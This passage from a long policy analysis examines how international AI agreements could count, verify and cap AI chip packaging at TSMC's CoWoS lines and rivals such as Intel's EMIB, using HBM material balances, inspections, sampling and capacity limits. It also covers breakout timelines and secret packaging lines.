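| **Missing** | **0** | **8,000** | **0** |

The plant is missing 8,000 memory stacks, enough for 1,000 packages, but no logic dies or interposers. If it had secretly built those packages from its declared parts, 2,000 dies and 1,000 interposers would be missing too. Perhaps someone miscounted the memory store or stole the stacks. The worst explanation is that the plant combined them with logic dies and interposers that it never recorded, so inspectors would also want to look at the loading dock. The missing stacks are just under 1 per cent of the month's arrivals, so they would not trigger the warning in BIS's HBM rule.

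The closing count is difficult because parts inside half-finished modules count as stock, and some of those modules will be in ovens or under moulding resin when inspectors arrive. Stopping the line to count everything would be expensive, so inspectors would probably have to record modules as they passed fixed points and check smaller areas by hand.

Scrap is even harder to count because plants discard loose dies, moulded modules and finished packages, and the final rejects may be at a different company, such as KYEC. Each building therefore needs its own balance, so that inspectors can trace a loss to one plant or to shipment between plants.

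Scher and colleagues include a useful rule for rejects. Broken and defective AI chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. The draft does not specify whether a failed module that has not yet been mounted on its substrate counts as an AI chip.

### How much a small error can hide

As another illustration, suppose a much larger line processes 100,000 interposer wafers a month, with 15 packages on each wafer and eight HBM stacks in each package. It would produce 1.5 million packages a month, containing 12 million stacks. The table is based on each package having the computing power of a Blackwell, about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

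| | Packages | HBM stacks | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly output before rejects | 1,500,000 | 12,000,000 | 3,750,000 |
| 2% reject rate | 30,000 | 240,000 | 75,000 if they worked |
| 1% discrepancy in HBM | 15,000 | 120,000 | 37,500 |
| Data centre that satellites can usually find | 4,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 |

The last row is based on the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become hard to find. A 1 per cent discrepancy in one month's memory balance would be enough to supply almost four data centres of that size. To rule out even one such data centre, the balance would have to be accurate to about 0.27 per cent.

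The plant could hide just as much by inflating its reject rate. If it reported 2 per cent but rejected only 1.7 per cent, it would have 4,500 working packages listed as scrap, or more than 11,000 H100-equivalents.

The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. It rests on a single open study, in which a program classified satellite images of data centres. The program found all the sites in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that if a government concealed a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, searchers could not rule out its existence.

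A cheat could also spread the theft over time, taking 4,000 packages over a year at about 333 a month, or 0.02 per cent of output. Inspectors should therefore keep a running total as well as monthly ones. Suppose honest counting errors are typically about 200 packages a month in either direction and are independent from month to month. In one month, 333 missing packages would not stand out much. Over twelve months, the honest errors would typically add up to about 700 (200 × √12), far fewer than the 4,000 stolen packages.

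Even a very accurate balance could not enforce the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored clusters. Seven Blackwells exceed that limit, and no inspector could find seven missing packages by comparing totals in the millions, so enforcing it requires tracking individual chips.

### Why memory is a useful second count

TSMC makes most of the logic dies that it packages. If it wanted to hide 1,000 packages, or a government forced it to, it could understate its output of dies, interposers and packages, and its own books would still balance. But it can't alter the sales records of its memory suppliers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. To hide the memory too, it would need help from a supplier, usually one in another country.

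Inspectors could also use HBM to identify which packages to count. Scher and colleagues note that a large amount of HBM is one of the features that distinguish AI chips from other advanced chips, such as those in smartphones. Inspectors could take their definition of HBM from existing US rules. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), these rules cover any HBM stack with a memory bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and BIS says that every stack in production exceeds that.

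Memory companies and packagers already have a strong reason to count HBM stacks carefully. HBM accounts for about half of an AI chip's production cost, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, so a buyer is unlikely to ignore a shortfall.

The memory count could also reveal undeclared packaging lines elsewhere, which inspectors at TSMC would not detect. Inspectors at the memory plants could add up all the stacks shipped and compare the total with the number that reached declared packagers. If SK hynix shipped ten million stacks and declared packagers received only 9.5 million, the other half million must have gone elsewhere, enough for 62,500 accelerators at eight stacks each.

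Inspectors could get this count wrong if they assumed the wrong number of stacks per package. Most H100s use only five of their six places for memory. If inspectors assumed six stacks in each of a million such packages, a million stacks could go missing without showing up in the balance.

The count would also miss memory stockpiled before the agreement. The seven million Samsung stacks that Chinese companies reportedly bought just before the American restrictions would be enough for 875,000 packages at eight stacks each. An agreement would need an opening declaration of existing stocks, and inspectors could not work out those stocks from current deliveries.

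### Identifiers, logs and inspectors

A balance compares totals, so it can't show which packages went where. To track individual packages, plants would have to give each one an identifier and link it to its parts. A complete record might show that package 5017 contains logic dies A and B and HBM stacks 1 to 8, passed final test on 3 March, and left for a particular system builder. If an inspector later found package 5017 in an undeclared data centre, the record would show who was last responsible for it.

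Plants already keep some of this information. TSMC doesn't publish its record-keeping practices, so the second column of this table is partly inferred from how packaging lines work.

| Record | Do plants keep it now? | What an agreement would add |
|---|---|---|
| Test results for dies and HBM | Yes, because lines accept only parts that have passed | Matching results from the suppliers |
| Final test results for packages | Yes, often at a separate company | Independent retests of a random sample |
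| Deliveries and shipments | Yes, for billing | Direct reports from both sender and receiver |
| Logs from bonders, ovens and testers | Very likely, for tracing faults | Copies that the plant can't alter |
| Links between each package and its parts | Probably for some products | A common format for all AI chips |
| Camera footage | Probably, for the plant's own security | Cameras that inspectors control |

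Tool logs would make false records much harder to maintain. A bonder must make at least ten placements for a Rubin-type package, one for each logic die and HBM stack. The 1.5 million packages in the illustration would need at least 15 million placements, and 4,000 secret packages would need at least 40,000 more. To hide them, a cheat would have to delete those placements from the bonder's log and make matching changes to the records of the ovens, saws and testers.

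*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a rougher check, in which inspectors estimate a chip plant's maximum output from its floor area or the number of lithography machines. At a packaging plant, inspectors could count bonders and testers. This would help them spot a second production hall, but it gives only an upper limit on output when the tools are not in full use.

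#### Fake identities

A serial number printed on a lid is easy to copy. A secret key stored inside the chip is a stronger identifier, and the chip can use it to prove its identity without revealing it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that Nvidia's H100 has such a key but think that existing chips would probably not withstand an attack by the most capable governments. Anyone who extracted the key could use it to pass off another chip as the original.

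A plant could ship a dead package under a good package's printed serial number and divert the good one. The plant's records would still balance, and an inspector counting boxes at the data centre would find the expected number. Only switching the chips on would expose the fraud, and even that might not work if the plant had copied the good chip's key. Inspectors at the data centre would therefore have to test the chips as well as count them.

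Identifiers also can't reveal a package that never received one. That is a job for the balance and the tool logs.

#### Sampling

Inspectors can examine a sample instead of every item. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample of the chips that a data centre is supposed to hold, and Wasil and colleagues suggest examining some chips partway through production. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that random sampling finds violations quickly when they make up a substantial share of the items.

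This would work well on the reject bin in the illustration. Suppose the plant claims 30,000 rejects in a month, but 4,000 of them work. If inspectors retest 30 at random, they have a nearly 99 per cent chance of finding at least one good package. If the plant hides only 333 good packages a month, inspectors would probably find none in the first month, but retesting 30 every month would give them about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one over the year.

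These odds assume that inspectors choose the samples themselves and trust the tester. Testers are also scarce. A simpler approach would be to destroy every reject in front of inspectors, even those that still work. The inspectors would still have to check that the plant had not substituted blanks. X-rays could help, because plain silicon has none of the copper columns and solder joints inside a memory stack.

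#### Cameras and searches at the gate

Arms control has precedents for continuous monitoring. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

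Chips are much easier to carry out than missiles. A cut Blackwell module is about 54 millimetres on each side, so if each were 2 millimetres thick, 4,000 would take up about 23 litres, less than a cabin suitcase. Inspectors would have to search parcels, bags and waste containers as well as lorries, and staff might not tolerate the searches for long. Cameras in the storage and scrap areas would be less intrusive, and inspectors could put numbered seals on containers moving between companies. A broken seal would show that someone had opened a container, but not what they had taken.

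#### Resident inspectors

Some governments already station inspectors permanently in private plants. The NRC has two at each American commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. Resident inspectors at a packaging plant could choose samples, watch the destruction of rejects and make unannounced stock counts. They could also ask workers about things the records leave out.

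Baker outlined a similar combination for advanced fabs, as a hypothetical rather than a recommendation. It included regular accounting reports, inspections for undeclared machines, checks for tampering and diversion, and continuous monitoring of the gates. Packaging would need more people or cameras than a fab, because the work may be spread over several buildings.

Once packages leave the final test building, the plant's records have to connect with checks elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods that governments could introduce in about a year to verify where exported chips are, who is using them and what for. Avellar and Grunewald think these methods could also support international agreements. A packaging count would provide a list of chips to check.

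### Protecting trade secrets

TSMC packages chips for companies that compete with one another. Weekly counts by product would reveal when Nvidia or AMD was preparing a launch and how well its chips were selling. Reject rates would give a competitor a good idea of costs, and a few photographs of a new interposer might reveal features of an unannounced design.

The inspectors' nationalities increase the risk of leaks. Under the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, so Chinese officials might watch a production line whose methods Chinese packaging companies would like to copy. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among their proposal's drawbacks.

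The main remedy is to limit what inspectors see. Wasil and colleagues propose giving inspectors enough access to detect a violation without exposing other details. In a packaging plant, inspectors might monitor the loading docks, parts stores, scrap area and bonder counters, but not see the temperature settings or chemical recipes. Baker notes that inspecting chip-making machines would probably be more disruptive and raise greater security concerns than inspecting chips shortly after production.

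The draft treaty contains rules for data centres that an annex on packaging could copy. Inspectors reviewing AI training data would work under supervision, the facility would log their access, and they could not remove storage devices. At particularly sensitive data centres, foreign inspectors would have less physical access and rely more on automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues mention that the IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect. Similarly, a company planning a new packaging plant could put the stores and scrap area where inspectors could reach them without crossing the production floor.

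Coded product names would help a little to hide customers' identities. The plant could report that it made 50,000 units of "design 14", along with each unit's computing power and number of dies and memory stacks. The treaty draft defines an H100-equivalent as a total processing performance of 15,824, so inspectors could convert the count to H100-equivalents without knowing the customer. However, few companies order packages with two reticle-sized dies and eight HBM4 stacks, so a competitor would easily guess that design 14 was Rubin. Codes would protect small customers and unusual designs better than they would protect Nvidia.

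Cryptography might let inspectors check the plant's records more closely without seeing the whole ledger. Each day, the plant could give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of the ledger, calculated so that any later change to the ledger would produce a different fingerprint. Inspectors would then choose entries at random, and the plant would reveal only those entries and prove that they were part of the original ledger. Scher and Thiergart discuss related methods for checking AI workloads without exposing code, and a list of packages is much simpler than a training run. The fingerprint would show that the plant had not changed the ledger afterwards, but not that the entries were accurate, so inspectors would still need to compare them with real dies and boxes.

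Every limit on inspectors' access also gives a cheater a place to hide things. If inspectors could not enter a room because it held a secret process, they would at least have to monitor everything going in and out.

### What nobody has tested

The case for a packaging count rests on arithmetic and on precedents from industries with different products. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research and development before use. They are more optimistic about simple physical inspections, which they think could begin immediately if governments granted access. Counting stock and sealing containers are more like these inspections than tamper-proof chips are, but even simple methods need procedures that a busy plant can follow.

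The most important missing number is the share of HBM stacks that well-run plants fail to account for through honest error. A discrepancy of 0.27 per cent would be alarming if they can account for all but one stack in 100,000, but it would mean very little if they routinely lose track of one in 300 between the loading dock, the bonders and the scrap bin. Public yield figures don't measure this, because a plant can know that 2 per cent of its packages failed without knowing exactly where each one went.

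It is also unclear how two rival governments would trust each other's part of the work. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would each verify that the other was enforcing the rules properly at home. If inspectors from both countries worked at the same plant, they would need procedures for disputed counts, and the plant would need to know whether it could keep shipping during a dispute.

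Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade a verification system and another tries to catch it, after which both revise their methods. A packaging company could run a realistic version without any treaty. It could ask a few employees to remove a known number of packages, relabel some good ones as rejects and alter the logs to match, while outside auditors tried to find the losses from the records and a limited number of visits. If the company repeated the test with 4,000 packages, then 400, then 40, negotiators could compare the smallest loss the auditors detected with the 10,000 H100-equivalents that satellites can find.

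## Capping packaging output or capacity

Governments that could count packages reliably could also limit them, but only two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include caps on chip production. One of the two, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would let its governing council limit how many AI chips members make each year. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and to expand modestly for approved uses.

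*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a scheme in which countries or blocs would allocate production quotas to their chipmakers. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above a set level, and those that broke the rules could lose the licence or their access to lithography machines and design software. The US Drug Enforcement Administration already sets similar yearly quotas for controlled drugs, based on its projections of legitimate demand, and OPEC coordinates oil output among countries.

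Both proposals would cap the number of chips, but neither singles out packaging plants as the place to do it. Anyone drafting a packaging cap would first have to decide what to count.

### Choosing a unit

Chip designers could work around a packaging cap that counted the wrong unit, much as the United States and the Soviet Union worked around an early arms control limit. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads as well as 1,600 missiles and bombers.

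| Unit | How inspectors would measure it | Other products it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Interposer wafers processed | Tool logs and interposer deliveries | Server processors, networking chips and programmable chips on the same lines |
| Packages shipped | Final-test and shipping records, sorted by product | Few, if the cap covers only AI accelerators |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Package count multiplied by the tested performance of each design | Some supercomputer chips |
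| HBM stacks attached | Memory makers' deliveries and the plant's own balance | Other chips that use HBM, such as some supercomputer processors |
| Installed tools | A physical count of bonders, moulding presses and testers | Everything the lines make |

The wafer is the easiest unit to start with because the industry already uses it. A designer facing a wafer cap would try to fit more computing power onto each wafer, for example by stacking logic dies, which takes up no extra interposer area. Removing memory would also free space, since two HBM stacks occupy about 240 square millimetres, or 8 per cent of a Blackwell-sized interposer. A cap on square metres of interposer would last longer, because TSMC may move from round wafers to large panels.

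A wafer cap would affect every customer on the line. Tom's Hardware notes that server processors and custom chips already compete with GPUs for packaging. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 would take capacity from American customers if both needed the same input, that input was scarce, and it would otherwise have gone to American chips. Under a wafer cap, all products on a CoWoS line would meet the first two conditions, so packaging an extra accelerator could mean packaging fewer server processors. TSMC allocates scarce capacity itself, so it would largely decide which customers lost out.

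Packages are easy to count but vary in size, so a cap on their number would encourage chip designers to make each one as large as TSMC could assemble. Designers would also stop using the limited slots for small, cheap accelerators, which might hurt universities and smaller companies more than the biggest AI developers.

**TPP** comes closest to measuring what an AI agreement is trying to limit. But it ignores memory bandwidth, so designers would focus on faster memory, which lets a chip do more useful work at the same TPP because it spends less time waiting for data. A designer could also switch off part of a logic die to stay under a cap. If a buyer could turn it back on, the chip would have more computing power than the inspectors had recorded. Inspectors could avoid this by counting the area of logic silicon in each package, much as BIS does when it calculates transistor counts, but then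 chips with defective areas would count too heavily against the cap.

**HBM** has the advantage that three companies supply nearly all of it and few other products need it. If a cap limited the number of stacks, designers would use fewer, faster ones, and the cap would become less restrictive whenever memory makers introduced a new generation. A cap on total bandwidth would stay effective longer.

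**Tools** stay in one place, so inspectors could count them on an occasional visit. But a plant can get more out of the same machines by running them longer, speeding up each cycle or reducing rejects. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which used payments and penalties to persuade farmers to produce less. A farmer who plants fewer acres can still grow more on each acre, just as a packaging company can get more out of each bonder.

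### A fixed wafer cap over several generations of chip

Suppose an agreement freezes packaging at 100,000 wafers a month, and 95 per cent of packages work. The first two rows of the table use the Hopper and Blackwell figures from earlier. The last two describe hypothetical successors with logic dies twice as powerful as Blackwell's. One keeps Blackwell's size, and the other has three logic dies on a 5.5-reticle interposer.

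| Chip | Packages per wafer | H100-equivalents per package | Packages per month | H100-equivalents per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 28 | 1 | 2.66 million | 2.66 million |
| Blackwell | 16 | 2.5 | 1.52 million | 3.80 million |
| Successor, same size | 16 | 5 | 1.52 million | 7.60 million |
| Successor, 5.5 reticles | 9 | 7.5 | 0.86 million | 6.41 million |

Monthly computing power nearly triples from the first row to the third, with no increase in wafers. Almost all of the gain comes from better logic dies. A wafer holds 28 Hopper dies, 32 Blackwell dies or 27 dies in the largest packages, so the number of dies per wafer hardly changes.

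The largest package would be the best choice under a package cap but a poor one under a wafer cap, because it wastes more of the wafer's edge. A limit of 1.52 million packages a month would allow 11.4 million H100-equivalents a month in 5.5-reticle chips, three times as many as with Blackwell, although TSMC would need about 178,000 wafers a month to make that many packages.

Negotiators could lower the wafer cap each time a better chip appeared, but they would have to renegotiate the number every year or two. Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues instead restricts research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them. If that restriction held, companies could do much less to get around a wafer cap by improving their chips, though they could still switch to designs finished before the agreement began.

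### Limiting output or limiting capacity

Under Article VI of the same draft, the council can limit production to prevent the "accumulation of excess chip production capacity", which could allow a rapid breakout. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can intervene. For a packaging plant, it means a rapid increase in chip output after a party leaves or breaks the agreement.

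The limit applies to annual output, however, and a plant can cut its output without losing capacity. DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end accelerators to ship in 2027. If 40 million were in use, about twice Epoch AI's count, and each lasted four years, replacing them would take 10 million a year, or 38 per cent of the forecast. A cap at that level would leave about 60 per cent of the lines idle, and their owner could restart them as soon as the agreement ended.

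A capacity limit would remove the idle machines. Plants could scrap them, sell them to makers of other products, or store them under inspectors' seals. Storage is the cheapest option but the weakest, because a party that decided to leave the agreement could break the seals and reinstall the tools within weeks or months. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a wafer fab has shut down. The same checks would work on an empty packaging plant, but they would reveal little about a half-idle one still making server processors.

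Owners would resist losing equipment they had just bought. Governments could compensate them, as the United States compensated farmers in the 1930s, but the payments could run to billions of dollars.

The draft treaty is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Its technical body would presume approval for chip sales between members, but any equipment transfer would need the agreement of the whole council, which would consider the risk that the buyer might leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can make chips for many. They worry that a country could join, build up its own supply chain and then withdraw. The draft would therefore restrict new equipment, but it has no explicit limit on the equipment that members already own.

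### How quickly output could rise

To compare a cap on output with a cap on capacity, suppose two parties each package 40,000 wafers a month under an agreement. The first has kept lines that can process 100,000, while the second has tools for only 40,000. Both leave the agreement on the same day and order more tools.

The table assumes that tools take nine months to arrive, in line with Chen's estimate, and that the parties need two more months to install them and get them working. The lines then grow by 5,000 wafers a month, about as fast as TSMC expanded in 2026 if the trade-press estimates are right.

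| Months after leaving | Party with idle tools (wafers per month) | Party without idle tools (wafers per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 11 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| 23 | 160,000 | 100,000 |

The second party takes 23 months to reach the level that the first reaches almost at once. The delay is somewhat longer, about 30 months, if capacity grows by a constant percentage. At 80 per cent a year, in line with TSMC's own forecast, growing from 40,000 to 100,000 would take about 19 months, after an 11-month wait for the first tools. Capacity can nearly double every year in normal times only because tools keep arriving from orders that the company placed months before. A party starting with no orders would have to wait for the first delivery.

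Packages ship about eight weeks after assembly, so in the first year the party with idle tools could ship ten months of output at the higher rate. That is 600,000 extra wafers, or about 9 million Blackwell-sized accelerators, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The other party would ship no extra chips in that time.

TSMC's history suggests that these estimates are reasonable. In July 2023, Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC was placing rush orders with equipment makers for its new packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan. Even with the building already available and suppliers eager to help, TSMC took about a year and a half to reach the 35,000–40,000 wafers a month that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2024.

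A real breakout could be slower, because after several years of frozen capacity toolmakers would have cut production and lost trained staff, and governments could order them not to supply the party that had left. It could also be faster if the party had ordered tools before leaving. An agreement could guard against this by requiring toolmakers to report large orders. With delivery times this long, inspectors would then have more than half a year's warning before any tools arrived.

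### Stockpiles of dies and memory

The party with idle tools would need about 19 million logic dies and 77 million HBM stacks to make its extra packages in the first year. If it had to wait for new dies, its first extra chips would ship about 16 weeks after the fab made the dies. If the parts were already in a warehouse, the lines could start at once.

A cap that applied only to packaging would let such a warehouse fill up. Suppose wafer fabs and memory plants keep making enough parts for 100,000 interposer wafers a month while packaging stays at 40,000. Each month, the plants make parts for 960,000 more packages than the cap allows. After a year, the stock contains 23 million logic dies and 92 million HBM stacks, enough for 11.5 million packages. A party that left the agreement and lost all its suppliers could still run its packaging lines at full speed for about seven months.

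Companies would rarely build up such a stock for commercial reasons. SemiAnalysis's estimate of Samsung's sales to China implies that the older memory sold there was priced at about $190–240 a stack. Even at that price, 92 million stacks would cost $17–22 billion. Fabs would probably sell the spare wafers to makers of phone and computer processors, and memory companies could switch some of their lines back to ordinary memory. A large stock in a country would therefore suggest that somebody expected the cap to end or planned to break it.

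The evidence on how long stored parts would last is indirect. Nvidia's stock of unsold H200s and China's bulk purchases of HBM suggest that companies expect finished chips and loose memory to stay usable for months, but they don't show whether a bare die would still bond well after five or ten years. The circuits in an unpowered die should change very little. The exposed solder tips and copper pads are more likely to degrade, because they can oxidise or absorb contamination, though dry, sealed storage slows this. Until someone tests old parts on a modern line, negotiators would be wise to assume that a well-kept stock stays usable for the whole length of an agreement.

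Stockpiled dies normally lose value as better designs replace them. If a treaty also froze chip design, as Scher and colleagues propose, a ten-year-old die could be as good as a new one.

Inspectors could prevent companies from building up large stocks by limiting unpackaged parts as well as packages. A rule might allow each company two months' worth of dies and memory at the permitted rate of production. With packaging capped at 40,000 wafers a month, that would be enough for 1.28 million packages. The draft treaty's monitoring would give inspectors the records they need. But the treaty's annual limit covers only "AI chips", so negotiators would have to decide whether two logic dies and eight memory stacks count as a chip before they are packaged together.

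### Building a packaging line in secret

A party could also evade a cap by assembling packages at a plant unknown to inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret wafer fabs infeasible at present because making frontier AI chips requires such a large and complex plant. They expect that even if smaller fabs became useful to a cheater, they would still be easier to find than the data centres that the chips went to. A packaging line might not be easier to find than those data centres.

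The line could be small. A line processing 1,000 wafers a month would have less than 1 per cent of TSMC's estimated capacity at the end of 2026. At 16 Blackwells per wafer and a 95 per cent yield, it would produce about 38,000 H100-equivalents a month, enough to fill nearly four data centres of the size that satellites can usually find. A line processing 100 wafers a month could fill one in less than three months. Its bonders would have to place 16,000 dies and memory stacks a month, or about 22 an hour if they ran around the clock, so one or two machines might be enough.

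The cost of adding packaging capacity is uncertain, but public figures allow a rough comparison with advanced wafer production. If TSMC's $6–13 billion for packaging and related items in 2026 pays for the 70,000–97,000 wafers a month that it is expected to add in 2027, each wafer of monthly capacity costs about $60,000–185,000. At that rate, a 1,000-wafer line would cost $60–185 million, though a tiny line would cost more per wafer because it would still need at least one of every machine. The same calculation for advanced wafer production gives about $360,000–440,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, if JPMorgan's forecast of 117,000 additional wafers refers to those processes. The two differ more in minimum size, because a leading-edge fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and hundreds of other tools before it can make its first useful wafer.

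Packaging tools are also easier to get than EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Members of a research group that favours a pause in AI training write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that each EUV machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Yole Group's *Semiconductor Back End Equipment Market Monitor* lists at least eleven significant suppliers of packaging and related equipment. Japan's DISCO has the highest revenue, followed by ASMPT, BESI, Kulicke & Soffa and Hanmi, with others such as TOWA and KLA further down. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous website, lists BESI for bonding, DISCO for cutting wafers and Advantest for testing on a CoWoS line. An agreement would therefore need cooperation from governments including Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

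Inspectors would also have to decide which machines to track. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a register of sensitive equipment, whose third tier covers hybrid bonders and equipment for making HBM and CoWoS-type packages. Hybrid bonders join copper directly to copper, so a register of them alone would miss the CoWoS process that Patel and colleagues describe, which uses solder and an ordinary flip-chip bonder. Covering every tool on a CoWoS line would bring in grinders, ovens and saws that packaging companies use for all sorts of cheap chips. Registering large moulding presses and bonders accurate enough for HBM might be a workable compromise.

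Satellites would probably not help much in finding a hidden packaging line. Koopmanschap and Barten note that analysts recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, and a packaging line gives off far less heat than thousands of accelerators. The line needs a clean room and a steady power supply, but so do many electronics factories. A cheater could also put it inside an existing packaging plant, where deliveries of wafers and chemicals would look normal. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding it through toolmakers' sales records, maintenance contracts and tips from staff.

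Even the 100-wafer version of a secret line would still need 3,200 logic dies and 12,800 HBM stacks every month. A cheater would have to divert them from fabs and memory plants that inspectors were already watching, or take them from a hidden stock. The line would also need interposers, and its yields would probably be poor at first. A cheater might accept losing a quarter of its packages, but it would then need a third more parts. Controls on dies and memory would therefore do more to stop a secret packaging line than searching for the building would.

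### Packaging, earlier steps or no production at all

The main argument for capping packaging is that it would affect relatively few other products, because AI chips fill most CoWoS lines but use only a small share of advanced logic wafers. Limiting all advanced wafers tightly enough to reduce AI chip output would also reduce the supply of chips for phones and laptops, unless inspectors could tell designs apart inside the fab. A packaging cap would also start to reduce shipments about eight weeks sooner than a cut in logic production.

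In the longer term, wafer fabs are a better place to apply a cap than packaging plants. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips and conclude that, when governments distrust each other, tracking chips from production is more useful than watching for new data centres. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* calls for a complete halt to new accelerators for training clusters, enforced through agreements with fabs and export controls on EUV machines. It argues that fabs are hard to hide, unlike data centres. A small packaging line is also easier to hide than a fab.

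Controls on EUV machines would take effect slowly, though, because fabs could keep making dies with the machines they already had. A ban on new machines would limit growth over several years without reducing current production. A packaging cap could cut output in the meantime.

Caps could also make monitoring harder by spreading packaging across more firms. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments can track new AI chips while a few plants make nearly all of them, but that tracking would become much harder if production spread, and that this loss would be difficult to reverse. If TSMC's packaging were capped, chip designers could pay other firms to copy the process, whereas few firms could build a rival to its most advanced fabs. A cap on logic dies for AI chips, with a matching cap on HBM, would give designers less to gain from new packaging plants.

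A ban on production would be easier to verify than a cap, because a single new accelerator would be evidence of a violation, whereas inspectors enforcing a cap of 500,000 packages a month would have to resolve every disputed count. Scher and colleagues consider a ban the fallback if governments can't monitor production or prevent smuggling. It would reduce the risk of diversion, but people would lose the benefits of new chips that only run existing AI systems. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants to confirm that they had switched to other products. The draft allows production to continue because Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible.

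In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a compromise called a "hardwired pause", under which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new AI models but could produce "inference-only" chips, which run approved models and are impractical for training. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, suggest in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the pause might last about ten years. The article in Mint lists controls on training-capable chips, lithography machines and rare earths, but not on packaging.

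Packaging lines could be a weakness in that plan. If some inference-only chips used CoWoS, the lines would stay busy and their operators would stay in practice throughout the pause. The researchers argue that anyone training a model well beyond today's frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard to hide. But at 100,000 wafers a month, existing lines could assemble 300,000 Blackwell-sized accelerators in about six days. If a party broke out of the pause, the delay would depend almost entirely on whether it already had the logic dies and memory.

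## AI accelerators that do not need TSMC's CoWoS

A count or cap on TSMC's CoWoS lines would cover only the chips packaged there. DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC will package 85.8 per cent of 26 million high-end AI accelerators in 2027, leaving about 3.7 million for other companies. Most of these will probably still combine logic dies with HBM, so inspectors could count them in much the same way at other plants. But some accelerators have no HBM, so a packaging count based on memory would miss them.

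### Other ways to connect logic and HBM

Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) is the most serious rival to CoWoS. Instead of using an interposer, Intel embeds small silicon bridges in the package substrate wherever two dies need a dense connection, and ordinary substrate wiring carries everything else. Intel has made EMIB packages in volume since 2017, and the generation it introduced in 2023 can connect up to eight HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps*.

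Newer memory needs more power, and in a conventional EMIB package the current has to spread sideways to reach the area above a bridge. EMIB-T, a newer version, has copper columns through the bridge itself. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026), a review of papers from a packaging conference, reports Intel's claim that this reduces voltage loss by 68–80 per cent. It describes EMIB-T as the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages, although TSMC is ahead on several features and has years of experience in volume production.

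Intel uses EMIB in its own server processors, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028*, no named outside customer was making AI chips with it in volume as of June 2026. Intel executive Mark Gardner has said that the first EMIB-T customer has reached tape-out, when a finished design goes to manufacturing, and that production will ramp up in 2027. UDN's *英特爾先進封裝設計定案 傳聯發科操刀的Google第九代TPU率先採用* reports speculation that the chip is Google's ninth-generation TPU, which the Taiwanese company MediaTek is helping to design. Intel has not named the customer, but the speculation is consistent with a report in Shilov's (2026) *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* that Google had chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L.

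Inspectors could use the same material balance at Intel's plant as at TSMC's, because a package would still contain a fixed number of logic dies and HBM stacks. The balance might even be more reliable at Intel's plant. If TSMC makes the TPU's logic dies, as MediaTek's work with TSMC on 2-nanometre designs suggests, inspectors could compare Intel's records with those of outside suppliers for both the logic dies and the memory. TSMC's own packaging plants have an independent supplier only for the memory.

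The number of rejects would be a bigger problem. According to TrendForce, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo put EMIB-T's yield in validation trials at 90 per cent, compared with TSMC's target of about 98 per cent for its 5.5-reticle packages. Kuo warned that going from 90 to 98 per cent would be much harder than reaching 90. If production started at 90 per cent, inspectors would have to account for about 11,000 rejects for every 100,000 good packages a plant shipped, more than five times as many as at 98 per cent.

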